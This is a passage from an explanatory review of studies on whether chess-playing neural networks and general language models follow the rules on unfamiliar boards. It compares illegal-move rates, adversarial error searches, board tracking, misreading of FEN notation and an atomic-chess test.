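In starting positions with the pieces rearranged, the network chose Stockfish's top move only about 23% of the time, but it chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 84% to 88% of the time. The top-ten figure is less impressive than it looks because at most 20 moves are legal in these positions, and Mészáros and colleagues estimate that players seriously consider only 12. If Stockfish's top ten all came from those 12, a random choice among the 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The program that always plays `d2d4` would match Stockfish's top move on 150 of the 959 Chess960 boards, or 16%.

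The complete games covered standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces. Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing every pawn. In standard chess and Chess960, the network played against five weakened levels of Stockfish. In Horde, it played against levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a related program for chess variants.

| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
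|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-move accuracy in these games | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of available points | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

The network's legal-move accuracy hardly changed from standard chess to Chess960, but its share of points fell from 61% to 36%. So a network can follow the rules on unfamiliar boards and still play much worse on them.

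But small differences in the rate of legal moves add up over a game. If errors were independent, the network would have a 97% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row in standard chess, 77% in Chess960 and 19% in Horde.

The network probably makes occasional illegal moves even on familiar boards. Its accuracy on standard games was 99.92%, and Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the errors might be due to unfamiliar boards, which arise when pawns promote. These made up 0.29% of the boards on which the network had to move, so it would have had to fail on more than a quarter of them to account for all the illegal moves. If it failed on 2.8% of them, as in the test set with extra pieces, they would account for only about a tenth of the errors. A perfect score on 1,000 test positions is consistent with occasional errors on familiar boards, since an error rate of 0.08% would produce no errors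 in such a sample about 45% of the time.

The Horde results best show how hard it is to interpret strategy. Mészáros and colleagues state that the network won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but their table gives 45 wins as Black. The 76 appears to be the total for both colours, which matches the overall score of 15%. They take its better results with Black to suggest that the network copes better with a new goal than with an unfamiliar army. But Black also won about 61% of the games between different levels of Fairy-Stockfish, so Black seems to be the easier side to play.

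They also note that the network, when playing Black, learns that capturing pieces is advantageous. Captures are usually good in standard chess too, so this may not be an adaptation to the variant. The prompt doesn't include the variant's name or goal, so the network can only infer them from the pieces on the board.

The gap between the variants appears smaller in the network's Lichess ratings, which were nearly the same in standard chess and Chess960. The network was rated higher than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on memorised openings, which Chess960 makes useless, while Stockfish searches for a move in the same way in both variants.

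However, they couldn't control who played against the network. It played people in only 14% of the rated standard games, which were very fast "bullet" games, but in 57% of the Chess960 games. Its opponents' average rating was 1572 in the standard games and 2041 in Chess960. The tournament allows a better comparison because the network faced the same five opponents in both variants.

Other networks can play better than this one without search. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It had the same number of weights as the imitating network, but it learned to estimate the value of each legal move and processed 16 times as many training examples. The imitating network also receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent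 to claim a draw. This weakness affects its results but not the legality of its moves. On Lichess, 41% of its bullet games were draws.

### What the network learns first

Mészáros and colleagues also followed the network during training. On one familiar puzzle with Black to move, they added up the probabilities of all the moves starting from each square. At first, the probability was spread almost evenly over the board. Partway through training, it had concentrated on the squares with black pieces, so the network had learned to move its own pieces. By the end, nearly all of it was on the knight that the network moved.

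This order is plausible, because whether a piece belongs to the player to move depends only on its colour and whose turn it is, while the legality of a move often depends on the rest of the board. But the result comes from a single board, and it doesn't show that the network learned a separate rule about colours. A partly trained network could favour the right squares for other reasons.

The researchers then tracked legality during training on 1,000 familiar puzzles and 1,000 puzzles of the deleted kinds. The network's top move became reliably legal on the familiar boards first and on the unfamiliar ones soon after. The total probability it assigned to legal moves rose later, again on the familiar boards first. Most of the change happened within the first million of 10 million training steps, and by the end all four measures were close to 100%.

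The delay on unfamiliar boards could mean that the network first learned legality in a way that depended on familiar positions, or that the unfamiliar puzzles were harder. Either way, the network learned to make legal moves on boards with extra pieces without ever training on one.

A high total probability for legal moves shows only that the network gives little probability to illegal ones. If the network gives 99% of its probability to one legal move, the total is at least 99%, even if the network can't identify the other legal moves. The measure therefore doesn't establish that the network has learned to identify all the legal moves, which is how Mészáros and colleagues describe the later stage.

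### Familiar pieces on unfamiliar boards

Scoring only the top move has a similar limitation, because a network can get a perfect score by finding one legal move per board, perhaps with a piece whose situation is entirely familiar. Its probabilities for the other moves can't fully show whether it distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones. Stockfish almost never recommends giving away a queen for nothing, so training pushes the probability of that legal move towards zero, just as it does for an illegal move. Researchers would have to look at the network's internal activity or train it to list the legal moves to find out whether it represents the difference.

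The movement rules are also mostly local. A rook slides along its row or column until something blocks it, and a second queen elsewhere on the board doesn't affect how it moves. The network has seen queens on many squares in training, but never two of the same colour at once. In this respect, an extra queen resembles the stray parenthesis in the bracket languages, which a network could ignore and still complete the string correctly.

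The similarity has limits, because the rules of chess apply to each piece separately. A network that applies what it learned about one queen to a second is doing what a player with an abstract rule would do. An extra queen also can't always be ignored, since it may block a path, pin a piece or give check.

A sharper test would therefore use only boards on which the extra piece determines whether the obvious move is legal. The boards crowded with knights and rooks come closest, because so many pieces in unusual places affect the moves of almost every other piece. The network scored lowest on these boards, at 90.2%, but a network that ignored how pieces block each other would score far lower.

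It would also help to compare the network with a method that finds the training board most like the test board and copies Stockfish's move from it. On the Chess960 starting positions, this method would probably find the standard starting position and copy a legal pawn move. On a crowded middlegame board, the copied move would often be illegal, because even a close match can have a piece on a different square. Nobody seems to have measured how this method performs on the test sets.

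The published results also come from only one trained network. On aⁿbⁿ and the bracket languages, networks that differed only in their random starting weights sometimes completed out-of-distribution prompts very differently. Chess training data are far more varied, which may reduce such differences, but confirming this would require repeated training runs.

Finally, the network receives a complete and correct description of the board before every move. Unlike a model that reads only a list of moves, it doesn't have to remember where the pieces went, so its illegal moves can't come from losing track of the position. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of the movement rules, but it doesn't test the ability to keep track of a game.

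## Why do other chess tests find that models break the rules?

The board-reading network chose a legal move on at least 96% of the boards in most of its unfamiliar test sets. Other chess studies from 2025 and 2026 report much worse results, with some models breaking the rules in more than half of the games or positions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies gave their models different inputs, and some searched for errors while others tested a fixed sample of boards.

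### Networks that see only the moves

A game of chess might begin `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`. This list doesn't show that the piece on g1 is a knight or that f3 is empty. A network that reads only the moves can therefore get the board wrong and make an illegal move even if it has learned the rules perfectly.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks of this kind, four on each of six collections of games. All were Transformers with 86 million weights. Three of the collections consisted of random legal moves (500,000, 2 million and 10 million games). The others were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between Stockfish and engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately. For each collection, they trained one network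 with the standard objective of predicting the next token and three with modified objectives.

On ordinary games outside their training data, the networks made legal moves between 94.7% and almost 100% of the time. The standard network trained on Lichess games reached 99.85%. If its errors were independent, it would break a rule in about 6% of games in which it made 40 moves.

Balogh and Jelasity then wrote a program that plays White and tries to make the network, playing Black, break a rule. On each turn, the program finds the network's most probable illegal reply to each of White's legal moves, and plays the move for which that reply is most probable. For example, if the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one move and 30% after another, the program plays the second. If the network's most probable reply overall is then legal, the game continues. The program wins if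 the network makes an illegal move or declares the game over when it isn't.

Each network played 1,000 such games, starting from the first ten moves of different training games. The program succeeded against the networks trained on random games at least 97% of the time. Against the standard Lichess network, it succeeded in about 39% of games, far more than the 6% expected from the error rate on ordinary games.

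White's moves are always legal, so the program doesn't break a rule of chess before the network does. Random play can produce any legal opening, so the networks trained on random games failed on sequences that were possible under their training distribution but unlikely to appear in an ordinary test set.

### After random openings

The standard Lichess network looked fairly robust, but its games had started from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with games that began with 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves per player. The table shows how often the network broke a rule against each of three kinds of opponent.

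| White's moves | Training openings | 10 random moves each | 20 random moves each | 30 random moves each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random legal moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| The legal move the network finds most probable | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the abstract rules for how the board changes. The first two rows support this conclusion. The third is less clear, because when White played the moves the network expected, the network failed less often after 10 or 20 random moves by each side than after familiar openings. The random openings were also longer than the familiar ones. A test starting from equally long stretches of human games would show how much of the increase in failures shown in the first two rows comes from randomness and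 how much from length.

Also, some of the failures are not illegal moves. In the third row, in most failures from familiar openings, the network declared the game over too early. About 70% of the Lichess training games do end early, usually because a player resigns, so this behaviour may partly reflect the data. But early endings in the data can't be the whole explanation. Random games never end by resignation, yet when the program searched for errors in the standard network trained on 10 million random games, about half of the errors it found were false endings. In nearly all the other cases, most failures were illegal moves.

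The failure rate per game also depends on game length. One modified objective trained networks to give every legal move equal probability, which should make the legal moves easier to learn. On ordinary games, the Lichess version made legal moves 99.98% of the time, better than the standard network. But it failed in 91% of its games against random moves, compared with 11% for the standard network.

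The standard network's games lasted about 50 moves on average after the opening, probably because it quickly checkmated an opponent that moved at random. Nothing led the other network to play well, and its games lasted about 132 moves. Many of them would have passed 150 moves, the longest length in training, and Balogh and Jelasity found that such networks suddenly become very unreliable beyond that point. Illegal moves and false endings account for only 17 of the 91 percentage points in their published breakdown. Failures beyond the training length would explain the rest, so much of the 91% may be a failure of length generalisation.

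Training on more games made the networks more robust under every objective. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 networks of a newer Transformer design, LLaMA, and these failed even more often.

### Following the board without choosing a move

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, tested whether networks can keep track of the board. Their networks read a list of moves and, after each one, predict the current position instead of the next move. The prediction covers the contents of each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, which castling moves and special pawn captures are available, and the values of two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 of these labels are correct.

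Walker and Lyons trained the networks on 10 million Lichess games, with the correct position supplied after every move, then tested them on new human games and on games of random legal moves. The random games averaged 328 moves and the human games 69, so they made a second version of the random set, cut to the same lengths as the human games. The table shows the percentage of positions that the largest networks, with 35 to 43 million weights, predicted without a mistake. SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent networks, which carry a state from one move to the next.

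| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

The Transformer's error rate was 0.04% on human games and 2.6% on random games of the same length. Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the difference. The networks also didn't do well on human games merely by memorising openings. About 17% of the test positions came after a sequence of moves that also began a training game, but every network still scored at least 99.93% on the remaining positions.

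Network size matters a lot. With about 8 million weights, the Transformer was right on only 74% of positions in human games and 39% of those in random games of the same lengths. Gated DeltaNet, at a similar size, scored 99% and 88%. A recurrent network's step-by-step update suits this task, as it suited the parity languages, but a larger Transformer can do nearly as well.

The scores for full-length random games make tracking look worse than it is. Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right in 87% of these positions, but both counters right in only 66%. The counters matter for some draws but don't affect how the pieces move.

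Still, a network could do this task perfectly even if it had learned little about which moves are legal. Every move in the input is already legal, so the network mostly has to take a piece from one square and put it on another, and it never has to compute whether a king is in check.

### Does a wrong board cause the illegal moves?

Balogh and Jelasity looked for a link in their own networks between tracking the board and making legal moves. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the board from the network's last layer. For some networks, they trained the probe and the network together, which should make the network represent the board more accurately. On Lichess games, the probes trained this way identified almost every square correctly. But the network was hardly more robust. About 35% of the searches for an error succeeded, compared with 39% without joint training.

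They also tried an attack in which White plays the moves that most confuse the probe. It was weaker than the direct search for illegal replies, and sometimes weaker than letting the network choose White's moves. When the attack produced an illegal move, they checked whether the move would have been legal on the board that the probe read. It would have been for only 2% of the illegal moves by the Lichess network trained together with its probe, and 19% of those by the standard Lichess network. When a network made an illegal move, its last layer usually contained enough information to show that the move was illegal.

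This suggests that the networks don't break rules simply because they no longer represent the board accurately. But this holds only if the networks use the information that the probe finds, and they may not. Balogh and Jelasity found that the changes to the last layer that would improve the probe were almost unrelated to those that would improve move prediction. The part of the network that chooses moves could be relying on a separate, less accurate record of the game. A stronger test would be to change the board information inside the network and see whether its moves change to match.

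### Language models with the board in front of them

General language models can receive the whole board in the prompt, so they don't have to remember any moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave several models 1,500 positions in a standard text notation called FEN, which lists the pieces row by row, and asked for the best move. They don't know what the models were trained on, so they built three sets of 500 positions that should be increasingly unfamiliar:

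- Opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each player, none of which occur in that database.
- Boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were illegal moves or contained no usable move.

| Model | Openings | After random moves | Random boards |
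|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The models gave each move in two notations. The rows for GPT models use the one that names the start and end squares, while the rows for Gemini and Claude use standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's rate of illegal moves on random boards is also too high. In 200 of its 500 answers there, it began explaining its thinking and reached the 1,024-token limit, and an answer cut off before it gave a legal move counted as illegal. Of the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal.

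Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the models don't generalise, because the rules for legal moves are the same in every position. They think an unfamiliar board might make it harder to find a good move but shouldn't make it harder to find a legal one.

### Kings in check

A player whose king is in check must move the king, capture the attacking piece or block its path. Any other move is illegal, even if the piece could normally make it. The side to move was in check in 270 of the 500 random boards, but in only 2 of the 500 opening positions and 17 of the 500 positions after random moves. Random placement often exposes the kings, and Pleiss and colleagues rejected only boards in which the side that had just moved was in check.

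The same rules apply to each set of positions, but each set exposes different mistakes. Ignoring check will almost never lead a model to make an illegal move in an opening, but it often will on a random board. In one example that Pleiss and colleagues discuss, White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured a piece with its knight. Both moves were illegal because they left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 found a legal move, though a losing one.

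Positions with the king in check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. The share was highest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made illegal moves on 21.9% of boards with the king in check and 0.9% of the others. That works out to about 59 illegal moves on the 270 boards with a check and two on the other 230.

Check doesn't fully explain the other models' results. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random boards. Random boards also differ from the other positions in piece count and pawn placement, so this rise could have several causes. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary familiarity on its own.

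### What reasoning changes

GPT-5 is the only model that Pleiss and colleagues tested at two levels of reasoning. The difference in illegal moves between those levels was larger than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with little reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the first two sets and about four-fifths fewer on random boards than it made with little reasoning.

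Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mostly helps the model use what it has memorised. They note that it used about 17,000 tokens per random board, compared with 3,400 per opening, and that each thousand tokens improved its moves by a smaller percentage on the random boards. But a harder problem normally takes more steps, whether the solver is recalling patterns or calculating. The drop in illegal moves from 65% to 12.4% on boards that almost certainly never occurred in training is easier to explain if the model was checking its moves against the rules, though not reliably.

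There are also no human results for these boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which chess players looked for double checks in a familiar and an unfamiliar notation. The unfamiliar notation slowed them down, but their error rate was below 1% with both. That task was much simpler than finding a legal move in a crowded random position given as a line of text.

The results for Claude and Gemini are from March 2026, at their lowest reasoning settings, and those for GPT-5 are from autumn 2025. Stronger models were released later in 2026. Reasoning alone made a large difference for GPT-5, so the high rates in the table are a poor guide to how often the newest models break the rules when they use more reasoning.

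### Models that misread the board

A model can also fail before it applies any rule, by misreading the text that describes the board. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found signs of this when they asked six models to evaluate positions. One set contained 500 impossible positions, such as ones with two white kings or a white pawn on White's first row. They told the models to check each position and refuse to evaluate illegal ones.

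| Model | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

Gemini was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, so its lead may not come from better knowledge of chess. Kimi's score includes 41 requests that failed for technical reasons. Without them, its score would be 80.6%.

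A high rejection rate shows that a model recognises illegal positions only if the model also accepts legal ones. Hu and colleagues also tested 500 legal positions without pawns, each in its original form and turned by 180 degrees. A board without pawns stays legal when turned, but the six models refused to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 turned boards (46%), compared with 355 of the originals (12%). In 818 of the refusals, the model stated that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one.

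FEN starts with the row where Black's pieces usually stand and ends with White's. On the turned boards, this order was usually reversed, and the white king stood on one of Black's two home rows in 444 of the 500. A model that relies on the usual order could easily assign pieces to the wrong side. Hu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because they had no access to the models' internal activity. If it's right, some of the illegal moves on random boards may also come from misreading the position, since Pleiss and colleagues described their positions only in FEN.

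### A rule stated in the prompt

In all of these tests, the models have to rely on rules they learned in training. With atomic chess, researchers can state a different rule and see whether a model uses it. The board and the pieces stay the same, but a capture causes an explosion that also removes the capturing piece and any neighbouring pieces other than pawns. A player can win by blowing up the enemy king. Giving up a queen to capture a defended knight next to that king would normally be a blunder, but in atomic chess it wins the game.

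*Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* (Co and Konuganti, ICML 2026 workshop) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions in which the usual rule and the atomic rule favour different moves. The models chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules. On average, their moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules.

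They also read the models' reasoning to find out what went wrong. In the most common kind of failure to combine the rules, a model's reasoning applied the explosion rule correctly at one point and identified the problem with a move, but the model still played that move.

This test measures whether moves are good, not whether they are legal, so its results can't be compared directly with the illegal-move rates. Co and Konuganti also chose positions where ordinary chess habits are misleading, so the ratio describes difficult cases rather than average play. A person who had played thousands of ordinary games and no atomic ones would also do worse at atomic chess. The most informative finding is therefore the gap between stating a consequence of the rule and acting on it.

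In rule extrapolation, by contrast, the prompt includes no explicit rule. To complete `bbaab`, the model has to apply a pattern it learned in training, and nothing in the task requires it to drop other learned patterns. On the atomic chess positions, a model that keeps following the patterns it learned in training fails.

### High scores from a small network

Models trained on chess positions make far fewer illegal moves than general models, but good results on chess puzzles may not show how well a model knows the rules. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a small network with 25 million weights that reads the board one character at a time, only on positions and their best moves. Its best version chose the right move in 84.6% of 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights trained on chess games, books and websites,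 scored 27.9%. On a different sample of puzzles, KinGPT scored 70.3% and C1-4B, a newer chess model with 4 billion weights, scored 53.6%.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison shows that a model can do well on these puzzles without a broad knowledge of chess, but not how KinGPT finds its moves. A network this small could still learn how the pieces move. Walker and Lyons's networks of a similar size keep track of the board almost perfectly in human games. Tang reports results only on puzzles, so we don't know what KinGPT would do with an extra queen or with pieces on random squares.

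How often the model made legal moves depended strongly on its training data. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made a legal move in 98.5% of the test positions, while one trained on positions from games between versions of Stockfish did so in only 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions, but the second version had only about 55,000 of them and much less training. The amount of data could explain the difference on its own, especially as Balogh and Jelasity found that larger datasets made their networks more robust.

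Tang also tested RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion weights, with and without a program that checks moves against the rules. Without the program, the model produced a legal move in 19.3% of positions. With ten attempts, it produced at least one legal move in 50.8%. When the program rejected illegal moves and listed legal alternatives, the rate rose to 95.3%. Copying a move from a list requires hardly any knowledge of chess, so a high legal-move rate with such a program is not evidence that the model itself learned the rules.

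### Comparing the tests

| Study | What the model receives | What it has to produce | What makes the test unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-reading network | The board | One legal move | Extra pieces, same-coloured bishops or new starting arrangements |
| Balogh and Jelasity | The moves so far | Legal moves for a whole game | An opponent that searches for errors, and random openings |
| Walker and Lyons | The moves so far | The exact position after every move | Random legal play |
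| Pleiss and colleagues | The board | One legal move | Random moves or random placement |
| Hu and colleagues | The board | An evaluation, or a refusal if the board is illegal | Impossible boards and turned boards |
| Co and Konuganti | The board under standard or atomic rules | A good move | A rule that makes familiar moves bad |
| Tang | The board | The best move | Only that the puzzles are new |

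The search for errors is the best-supported reason for the different results, because Balogh and Jelasity tested the same network with and without it. On ordinary games, the standard Lichess network looked as reliable as the board-reading network does on familiar boards. It failed in more than a third of games against an opponent that examined the network's probabilities for every illegal reply. The board-reading network has been tested only on fixed sets of boards, with one move per board, and in ordinary games against opponents that weren't trying to make it break a rule. It could therefore have similar weaknesses that its 96% result doesn't show.

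The effect of having to track the board is harder to assess. Tracking makes the task more difficult, as the results on random games show, but general language models make many illegal moves even with the full board in the prompt. These models also differ from the board-reading network in almost every other way. For example, that network was trained only on chess boards and their best moves. None of these studies trained the same kind of network once on boards and once on move lists, which would test the effect directly.

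King safety is a common difficulty for very different models, though not the only one. All four of the board-reading network's illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles were with pinned pieces, and almost all of GPT-5's illegal moves with moderate reasoning were in positions where its king was in check. In both cases, the moves were illegal because they left the king open to capture. Among Balogh and Jelasity's networks, those trained on random games made most of their errors with king moves, but the standard networks trained on the large collections of human and engine games made most of theirs with pawns.

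The evidence on king safety comes from sorting errors after the test, but boards with a check also differ from other boards in other ways. For example, they usually have far fewer legal moves, so even a random choice is more likely to be illegal. Researchers could avoid this problem by using pairs of boards that are identical except for one distant piece, which gives check on only one of them. If the two boards in each pair also had similar numbers of legal moves, any difference in errors would come mainly from the check.

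GPT-5 provides a direct test of the effect of reasoning, and atomic chess provides one of the effect of a changed rule, though only on the quality of moves. Walker and Lyons's random games of matched length are the cleanest test of unfamiliar play, but they measure how well models keep track of the game, not whether their moves are legal. The most useful next experiment would be to start from boards with an extra queen and have Balogh and Jelasity's program play against the board-reading network, which doesn't have to keep track of the game.
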